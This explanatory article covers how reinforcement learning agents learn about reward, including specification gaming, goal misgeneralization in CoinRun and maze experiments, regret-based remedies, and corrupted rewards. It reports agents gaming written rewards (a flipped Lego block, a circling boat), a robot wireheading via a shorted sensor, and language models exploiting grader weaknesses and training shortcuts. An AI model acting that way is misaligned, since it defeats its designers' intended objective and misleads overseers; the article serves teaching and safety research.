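# How reinforcement learning agents can learn about reward other than by sampling it

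## What a reinforcement learning agent normally sees of its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards decisions that lead to more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve the answers of large language models. The designers choose the reward so that collecting it amounts to doing the task they have in mind, but the agent usually sees only the rewards that its own attempts produce. Different tasks can produce the same numbers, so researchers have looked for other ways to convey to an agent what it should pursue.

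### States, actions and the reward function

In this example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid of squares. It starts in the bottom left, a charger stands in the top right, and a flower bed fills the centre. At each step the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, but a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. One attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the charger.

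The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, here the squares the robot can occupy, and $A$ is the set of actions, here the four moves. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On this grid every move has one certain outcome, but if the robot's wheels could slip, the same move might lead to different squares. The reward function $r(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each such step, and the robot's designer has chosen 1 for any step onto the charger's square and 0 for every other step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state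 and action, not on the route that led there.

A single step yields a transition $(s, a, r, s')$, which records where the robot was, what it did, the reward it received and where it ended up. The reward $r$ is a sample of the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to every move from every square. The robot can make four moves from each of eight squares (the ninth ends the episode), so the function has 32 values, two of them 1 and the rest 0. A robot that happens to walk straight to the charger has seen four of the 32.

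A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, the theory adds up the rewards that follow from a given moment, each one shrunk by the discount factor once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

This sum is the discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a four-step route to the charger has a return of $0.9^3$, about 0.73, and a six-step route has a return of $0.9^5$, about 0.59, so discounting favours the shorter route even though both end with the same reward of 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when episodes never end. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, also interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as assuming a one-in-ten chance that the interaction ends at each step. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state.

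### How a standard learner uses reward

An agent that knew both $p$ and $r$ would need no trial and error on a grid this small. It could work backwards from the charger to calculate the best move from every square, a technique called dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning methods are for the more common case, in which the agent knows neither function or the problem is too large for this calculation.

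One of the oldest of these methods is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s, a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After every transition it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket add up to a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the new state. The bracket subtracts the old entry from this estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference is added to the entry. If the new state ends the episode, the new estimate is just the reward.

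Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that every entry starts at zero. The table doesn't change while the robot wanders and receives 0 at each step. When the robot first enters the charger's square, from the top middle square, the entry for "right" in the top middle square rises from 0 to 0.5. In a later episode, the robot moves right from the top left square to the top middle one. The reward is 0, but the top middle square now has an entry of 0.5, so the entry for "right" in the top left square rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$, or 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the one place where reward occurs. After enough episodes, the entries along a shortest route settle at 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, counting back from the charger.

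The reward function appears in the update only once, as the reward for the transition the robot has just made. The update is the same whether that number comes from a formula, a lookup table or a person pressing a button. Transitions the robot never makes contribute nothing. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, so Q-learning agents commonly take a random action a small fraction of the time.

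Thirty-two combinations are easy to cover, but a video game in which each state is an image has far too many, so a neural network replaces the table. Designers train the network on stored transitions, each of which includes a reward sample. The network then also outputs estimates for states the agent has never visited, and those estimates have not been checked against any reward sample.

### Querying a reward function and inspecting it

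The program behind the robot's reward could be a single line that returns 1 if the new square contains the charger and 0 otherwise. You can get information from such a program by querying it, which means submitting a situation and receiving a value, or by inspecting it, which means looking at how it computes the value. An agent or designer who can inspect the program has source access.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has only a weak form of querying, since it gets values only for the transitions it makes. A stronger form would let it ask about any transition on the grid. Even with all 32 values, the agent could not distinguish the rule "1 for reaching the charger" from the rule "1 for reaching the top right corner", because the charger is in that corner and both rules give the same values. Inspecting the line of code would show which rule is right, because the line refers to the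 charger and contains no coordinates.

Hiding the reward function's code from the agent is a convention. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world, so the code usually exists. Textbooks place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to alter it, but an agent can know a rule without being able to change it.

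One advantage of this convention is that an algorithm that needs only numerical rewards works on any task, including one where a person assigns the scores and there is no code to read. Access to the reward function's code also doesn't solve a task by itself. The reward function for chess fits on one line, but knowing it doesn't make someone a strong player. Still, by 2019 researchers were asking what a deep learning system could do with a known reward function besides sampling it.

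### Intended objective, written reward and learned goal

The designer's intended objective is for the robot to reach the charger without crushing the flowers. The written reward, which is the rule the designer coded, gives 1 for reaching the charger and leaves out the flowers. Six shortest routes lead from the start to the charger, and four of them cross the flower bed in the centre square. All six have the same return, so a robot that has learned to maximize the written reward may well trample the flowers every day.

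*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a real case of this kind. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Getting high written reward in a way that defeats the intended objective is called reward hacking or specification gaming. A fuller rule would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

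The learned goal is the objective that best explains what a trained agent does, including in situations it did not meet in training. Suppose the robot has a camera, and its charger was in the top right corner in every training episode. Somebody then moves the charger to the bottom right. If the robot still drives efficiently to the top right corner, its learned goal was to reach that corner. Shah, Varma and colleagues also define goals by behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Under their definition, a goal fits an agent in some setting if the agent's behaviour there amounts to performing that task well. The agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

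The term goal misgeneralization applies only to agents that stay competent in a new setting while pursuing something other than the rewarded goal. A robot that drives into a wall and stays there has lost competence, which is a different and often milder failure because a stuck robot does little.

Shah and colleagues ran one of their experiments in a gridworld too. The agent gained 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no reward, but each destroyed the first monster that ran into the agent carrying it. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were well worth collecting. It was then tested on 200-step episodes. By the later part of these episodes, it had often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included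 stretches without monsters, collected shields at that stage no more often than an agent moving at random. Both agents were trained with the same correct reward function, and only the situations in which they sampled it differed.

The two gaps therefore need different repairs. A penalty for stepping on the flower bed brings the written reward closer to the intended objective, but it does not fix a robot that heads for the corner even when the charger is elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes clear that both faults can occur in the same system.

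Terminology varies between papers. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes ideal, design and revealed specifications. The ideal specification corresponds to the intended objective, and the design specification to the written reward. The revealed specification is the system's observed behaviour, which a learned goal is meant to explain. Confusingly, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "intended objective" to mean the reward used in training, which is the written reward.

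### How graders train language models

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and this fits the MDP scheme without much strain. In the notation of *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the state is the prompt together with the tokens produced so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself. Before its final answer the model typically writes out intermediate steps, and this working is its chain of thought. In the simplest arrangement a reward arrives only at the end and depends only on the answer: 1 if it is correct, 0 if not. The program, model or person that assigns the score is the grader. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) employs four automatic graders:

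- an exact comparison with the right answer
- a checker for mathematical equivalence
- a second language model that replies yes or no
- a program that runs the model's code against test cases

The second language model receives the question, the right answer and the proposed answer, but not the chain of thought.

Medical or legal advice rarely has one right answer, so designers give the grader a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compute the score by adding up the weights of the criteria a response meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. If a rubric has two desirable features, worth 5 and 3, and one fault, worth −4, a response with the first feature and the fault scores $(5 - 4)/8$, or 0.125. Training then adjusts the model to raise its expected score. The algorithm in this study compares several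 responses to the same prompt, so training favors a response that scores above the model's other attempts.

The choice of grader affects the result, but a grader that agrees better with reference judges doesn't always produce a higher-scoring model. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, it scored 0.37 with one grader and 0.46 with another, even though the first agreed better with their reference judges.

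Language models depend on samples of reward just as the robot does. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that a model with a success rate of zero on a task cannot improve by this method, and the robot is in the same position until it first touches the charger. Here too, the rule that determines the reward is often available to read. OpenAI's *Graders* page documents a service, which the company is now phasing out, that lets a developer supply the grader as a short Python function that takes the model's output and returns a number. Training uses that number and not the function's source code, although the source is on file. The same page warns that models sometimes learn to exploit weaknesses in a grader that is itself a model, and advises developers to look for outputs that the grader scores highly but human experts score poorly.

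Reward samples are only one source of information about what an agent should pursue. For the robot on the grid, the others would be these:

- **Demonstrations.** A person steers the robot to the charger by a route around the flowers.
- **Feedback about other situations.** While in one square, the robot receives information about the reward in another.
- **Code.** The robot, or its planning software, has the line that computes the reward.
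- **Gradients.** If the reward varies smoothly, for instance with distance from the charger, its gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise it most.
- **Written descriptions.** These may be instructions such as "reach the charger and keep off the flowers", or documents about how a grader awards its marks.
- **Knowledge of the designer.** If the designer wrote the reward with a bare floor in mind, the lack of a penalty for trampling flowers is weak evidence that trampling them is acceptable.

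## CoinRun: two goals that earn the same reward in training

More episodes of the same kind would not have helped the robot whose charger always stood in the top right corner, because each one would have fit both goals.

### Why matching rewards leave the goal open

Suppose two reward functions, $R$ and $R'$, give the same value on every transition an agent makes in training. Suppose we run a learning algorithm twice with the same initial settings and random numbers, once with rewards from $R$ and once with rewards from $R'$. The agent's first action is the same in both runs, so it makes the same transition and, by assumption, receives the same reward. Its first update is then the same too, as are all later actions, rewards and updates, so both runs end with the same policy.

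No learner that uses only these samples can tell $R$ from $R'$. Its policy's behavior where they differ depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Sources of this bias include the network's design, the learning algorithm and the format of the images the agent sees.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result that does not require the rewards to match. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training situation. If a training method can return any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result doesn't establish how often this happens, and a method biased toward the intended goal could avoid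 it. In one example, an agent learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. It may learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict how the engineer would label it, and the two differ once the faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "get to the end"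 earned identical rewards. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. To find out how many, the researchers measured how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. The trained agent missed visible coins slightly less often than this baseline, so it may not have been wholly indifferent to them. The miss rate fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and fell further with more such levels.

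Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. Given an agent's path, it compares the probability that the agent is pursuing some reward function with the probability that it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if the first probability is higher and the reward is low. On a 20-by-20 grid, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was only 0.07 for a path that was random until it joined a memorized route. The calculation is impractical for large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

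### What the agents learned instead

"Get to the end" only roughly described the CoinRun agent's learned goal. The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future return. Training used the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. These estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers then made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. The same rewards had produced two different goals, neither of which was the coin. The critic assigned high value to being at the wall, while the actor moved right.

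The robot's problem also appeared in a maze where the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, and the agent went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random locations, so it couldn't rely on position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The training rewards didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

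Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that their choices were more arbitrary than a general preference for colour over shape. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. Most of a group of 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents chose the line when it was green. These agents had probably learned to find their target in the green grid. All the agents went through the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their training levels. For some of the test choices, therefore, changing the seed was enough to change the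 learned goal.

In the keys-and-chests test, unlike the others, the training rewards were inconsistent with the wrong goal that the agent learned. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by picking up every key it could find. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. The training rewards did not fit the rule "1 for every key", because picking up a key earned nothing, but the agent still learned to collect keys because doing so was nearly always a good idea. An agent can thus learn a wrong goal even when its reward samples contradict it, provided that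 pursuing that goal in training leads to much the same behaviour as pursuing the right one.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether such outcomes are predictable. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different goals. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each of the 108 agents whose training mazes contained only the goal object, the researchers used some of the agent's choices to fit one score per object. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be this consistent.

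In these mazes shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the gem result, so neither preference seems to be general. The first-stage goal still influenced the agent after the second stage, even when the new goal object shared no feature with the old one. Brown and Young built a simple model of how training changes an agent's preferences. Fitted only to one-stage agents, it also predicted the choices of two-stage agents. They used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, which is a limitation given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds.

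The problem also occurs outside small games and outside reinforcement learning. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* includes Gopher, a language model that picked up a task from a few examples in its prompt and then asked redundant questions. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes 2026 experiments in which language models learned to exploit shortcuts in their training environments. This can happen even when the reward function is designed correctly, and the exploits carried over to new tasks.

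### Using new levels without their rewards

One remedy is to keep both candidate goals and look for situations in which they differ. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The algorithm is proprietary, so only its outline is public. They class it as a diversification method, one that produces several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features.

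The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards. It mostly moved right, and it saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

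The researchers tried two ways of using these candidates. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two, which makes sense when a single route can satisfy both. For the other version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function supplying its rewards. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

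| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent only slightly outperforms the baseline, and Armstrong and colleagues think its lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. This baseline is a simple scripted agent, not the invisible-coin measure, so the percentages can't be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues.

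The best score depended on a person choosing between the two candidates, which supplied one bit of information that the training rewards did not contain. The prudent agent did without that choice and improved on the standard agent by about half as much. Both versions needed images from the new levels, and the person's choice could help only because one of the two candidates was right.

### Training for minimax expected regret

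The other remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, start from the fact that standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. A rare kind of level barely affects that average. They propose that training should instead aim to reduce regret, the amount by which an agent's return falls short of the best possible return in the same level. If $V^R(\pi; \theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the reward function $R$, the expected regret is

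$$G^R(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \theta) - V^R(\pi; \theta)$$

For a distribution of levels $\Lambda$, the regret $G^R(\pi; \Lambda)$ is the average over the levels in it. Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the distribution that is worst for that policy:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi; \Lambda)$$

A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. In CoinRun these are the levels where the coin is away from the end. Suppose that 1% of training levels are of this kind, that an agent gets a return of 1 if it collects the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and that delay costs nothing. A policy that seeks the coin then compares with one that runs to the end as follows:

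| | Seeks the coin | Runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the coin at the end | 1 | 1 |
| Return with the coin elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Average return in training | 1 | 0.99 |
| Largest regret an adversary can cause | 0 | 1 |
| Average return if 90% of later levels are distinguishing | 1 | 0.10 |

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at the one that runs to the end, which is only 0.01 short. That policy would fail in nine out of ten later levels. If training instead has to come within 0.02 of the smallest possible maximum regret, it can't stop at this policy, because an adversary can choose levels that all have the coin elsewhere and raise the regret to 1.

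Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that training tolerates. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of levels are distinguishing, training on average return can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal. But a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every distribution of levels that the adversary could have chosen. This is because the policy's regret on later levels can't exceed its regret on the adversary's worst choice, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above the smallest possible worst-case regret. That minimum is zero if the agent can see which level it is in, since it could then act optimally in all of them. If the agent can't see everything relevant about its level, the minimum may be above zero, which weakens the guarantee.

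If the agent is trained for the worst-case return, without subtracting the best possible return, the adversary can choose levels that nobody can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. Every policy gets 0 on these levels, so the agent learns nothing. When the researchers tried this, for most training mixtures around 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable. A regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing by picking unsolvable levels, because they have no regret.

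### How well regret-based training works

The experiments used three grid mazes: one where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents mostly on distinguishing levels. Agents given standard training pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Since 2% had been enough in CoinRun, designers can't rely on a single percentage.

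The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods trained the agent to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most capable combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, trained the agent to pursue the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried.

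Exact regret requires the best possible return for each level, which the researchers could compute because their mazes were small. The practical substitute replaces it with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. This fails badly in keys and chests, because an agent seldom gets a high return by luck in a level with few chests. The estimate then makes it look as if the agent has little left to learn from the level, and ACCEL did worse than standard training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which training concentrates on levels where the agent does poorly because of randomness. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

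An adversary also can't select levels that never come up. Every regret-based method failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, except ACCEL with exact values, which still needed some. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mixture had no distinguishing levels.

Longer standard training is a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, continuing standard training past 200 million steps gradually corrected the agent's goal. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps corrected it less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

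### What more varied training can and cannot buy

Varied training levels teach an agent which of two goals to pursue only if the goals require different behaviour in some of those levels. CoinRun's 100,000 levels were varied enough to teach the agent to handle levels it had never seen, but the coin was at the end of every one. Separating the goals slightly may not be enough either. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

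Each addition rules out only the rival goals that it exposes. Placing the coin at random separates it from the end of the level, but leaves open whether the agent should pursue the coin's colour or its shape. To test for that, someone has to think of adding levels with objects that share only the coin's colour or only its shape. Reading the policy can help if it is simple enough, which a large neural network is not. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained in a maze whose goal and lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that exact layout but not to reach the goal in general.

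With regret-based training, designers don't have to guess the rival goal, but they still need a simulator that can produce levels that expose it. If no such level is available before deployment, the agent needs another source of information about the reward. Demonstrations are an obvious candidate, but they can be ambiguous too, because an expert's behaviour may be optimal under several reward functions.

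Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary seeks out. A designer is most likely to have made a mistake in the reward for these corner cases, and an agent that trains on them repeatedly would learn the mistake thoroughly.

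## Corrupted rewards: when the observed number may be wrong

In CoinRun, every reward the agent received was correct, and training went wrong because of the levels it left out. A reward can also be wrong in a place the agent has visited. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, causing it to observe the maximum reward. No matter how many samples the robot collects there, they will all be wrong in the same way.

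### True reward and observed reward

To model such cases, Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function to the MDP and call the result a corrupt reward MDP. The true reward function $\dot{R}$ gives each state a value between 0 and 1 that reflects what the designers want. The corruption function $C$ turns this value into the number that the agent observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The subscript in $C_s$ means corruption can differ from state to state. In the kitchen the robot's sensor works, so $C_s$ returns the true reward. In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The robot knows which room it is in and observes $\hat{R}(s)$, but not $\dot{R}$ or $C$.

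The definition covers errors from any cause. These include wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward channel, and mistakes in the written reward. Because of one such mistake, a boat-racing program kept circling in a lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race.

Random noise is a milder problem because it averages out. Even a biased signal can be corrected if the designer knows the error rates. Suppose an automatic judge passes 90% of the tasks an agent completes and 20% of those it doesn't. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, subtracting 0.2 from each score and dividing by 0.7 gives an estimate that is right on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats a vision model's verdicts as a noisy signal of this kind, and credits the general method to Wang and colleagues (2020). The method needs an estimate of the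 error rates, which the house robot cannot get from its own readings.

### Why every policy can fail

Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, but Everitt's group calculates regret from the true reward. Let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ over $t$ steps in environment $\mu$. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment the agent might face.

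Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Take any environment $\mu$. Its mirror image $\mu^-$ has the true reward $\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The agent can't rule out any function, so it may be facing $\mu^-$.
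2. Both environments produce the same observed rewards, because $C^-_s(\dot{R}^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot{R}(s))) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$. Any policy therefore behaves identically in both.
3. At every step the two true rewards add up to 1, so $G_t(\mu, \pi) + G_t(\mu^-, \pi) = t$.
4. Let $M$ be the highest total that any policy can reach in $\mu$, and $m$ the lowest. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in $\mu^-$, where its total is $t - m$.
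5. The regret of $\pi$ is $M - G_t(\mu, \pi)$ in $\mu$ and $(t - m) - (t - G_t(\mu, \pi))$ in $\mu^-$. These add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more.
6. Choose the environment with the largest gap $M - m$. That gap is the largest regret any policy can suffer, and every policy risks at least half of it.

Suppose the house robot can spend 100 steps in the kitchen, where it observes a reward of 0.8, or in the shower, where it observes 1. In one possible environment, the kitchen reading is correct and the shower's true reward is 0. In another, the shower reading is correct and the kitchen's true reward is 0.2.

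| Where the robot spends its time | Regret if the shower reading is wrong | Regret if the kitchen reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 0 | 80 |
| Shower only | 80 | 0 |
| Half in each | 40 | 40 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 80, so the larger is at least 40 for every policy. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state exactly what one assumes about the errors.

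### A few faulty states are enough

One natural assumption is that only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues suppose that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory where they built the robot, and that at most $q$ of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. At least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have at least 0.9, and so on.

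An agent could still go wrong here by chasing the highest reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that even a more careful Bayesian agent, which treats readings only as evidence about the true reward, can do almost as badly as possible. Such an agent starts with initial beliefs (a prior) about which true rewards and faults are likely, updates them as it explores, and then maximizes the true reward it expects.

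An agent might visit ten rooms with reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, knowing that at most two of the sensors are faulty. Thinking faults unlikely, it settles in the room that reads 1. But it would have seen the same readings if two sensors were faulty, with that room's true reward being 0.1 and the true reward of the room that reads 0.1 being 1. In that case it would lose 0.9 at every step, and staying longer would give it no reason to leave.

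A different prior would only make the agent fail in a different environment. If the agent distrusts a reading of 1 and prefers the room that reads 0.9, it does badly in an environment with the same readings where that room is the bad one. For nearly every prior, the worst-case regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states outside the safe set. With 2,000 rooms and two faulty sensors, it would be 0.9995.

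This result is about the worst case. The Bayesian agent still minimizes the regret it expects under its own beliefs, and it would seldom lose much if faults occurred in rooms at random. Everitt and colleagues don't want to rely on faults being random, because in all of their examples the faulty state was the one the agent preferred. An agent that searches for high readings will tend to find the sensors that read too high.

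Choosing at random among states with high observed reward limits the damage from corrupted rewards without any new information. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. With two faulty rooms out of 2,000 and a threshold of 0.968, at least 64 rooms qualify. Accepting any of them loses the agent up to about 0.03 per step. Its chance of picking a faulty room is at most 2 in 64, which adds up to about 0.03 to the expected loss. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06 per step.

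Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and most other squares had 0.1. A single faulty square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
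| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three settings, so nothing in its own data showed that it was failing. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs, since a single random choice can land on the faulty square. In theory, the threshold should be 0.8 for one faulty square in 25, but agents using it did poorly when there was only one goal, because high rewards were too rare on that grid to satisfy the theory's assumption.

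### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the reward of showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. If it could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower, the short circuit would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled reinforcement learning. In state $s$, the agent sees a randomly chosen state $s'$ together with $\hat{R}_s(s')$, the reward of $s'$ as observed from $s$. The observed reward is blank if $s'$ can't be observed from $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can observe the reward of only its current state.

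Whether reward information can be wrong now depends on the state the agent is in when it receives it. In a corrupt state, the information may be wrong about any state's reward, but in a non-corrupt state it is correct for every state observable from there.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows that at most one of them is corrupt. The pairs below list the reward of the first state and then that of the second:

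| | Seen from the first state | Seen from the second state | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. Only (1, 0) would require both to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, both states report the rewards as (0, 1), so any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

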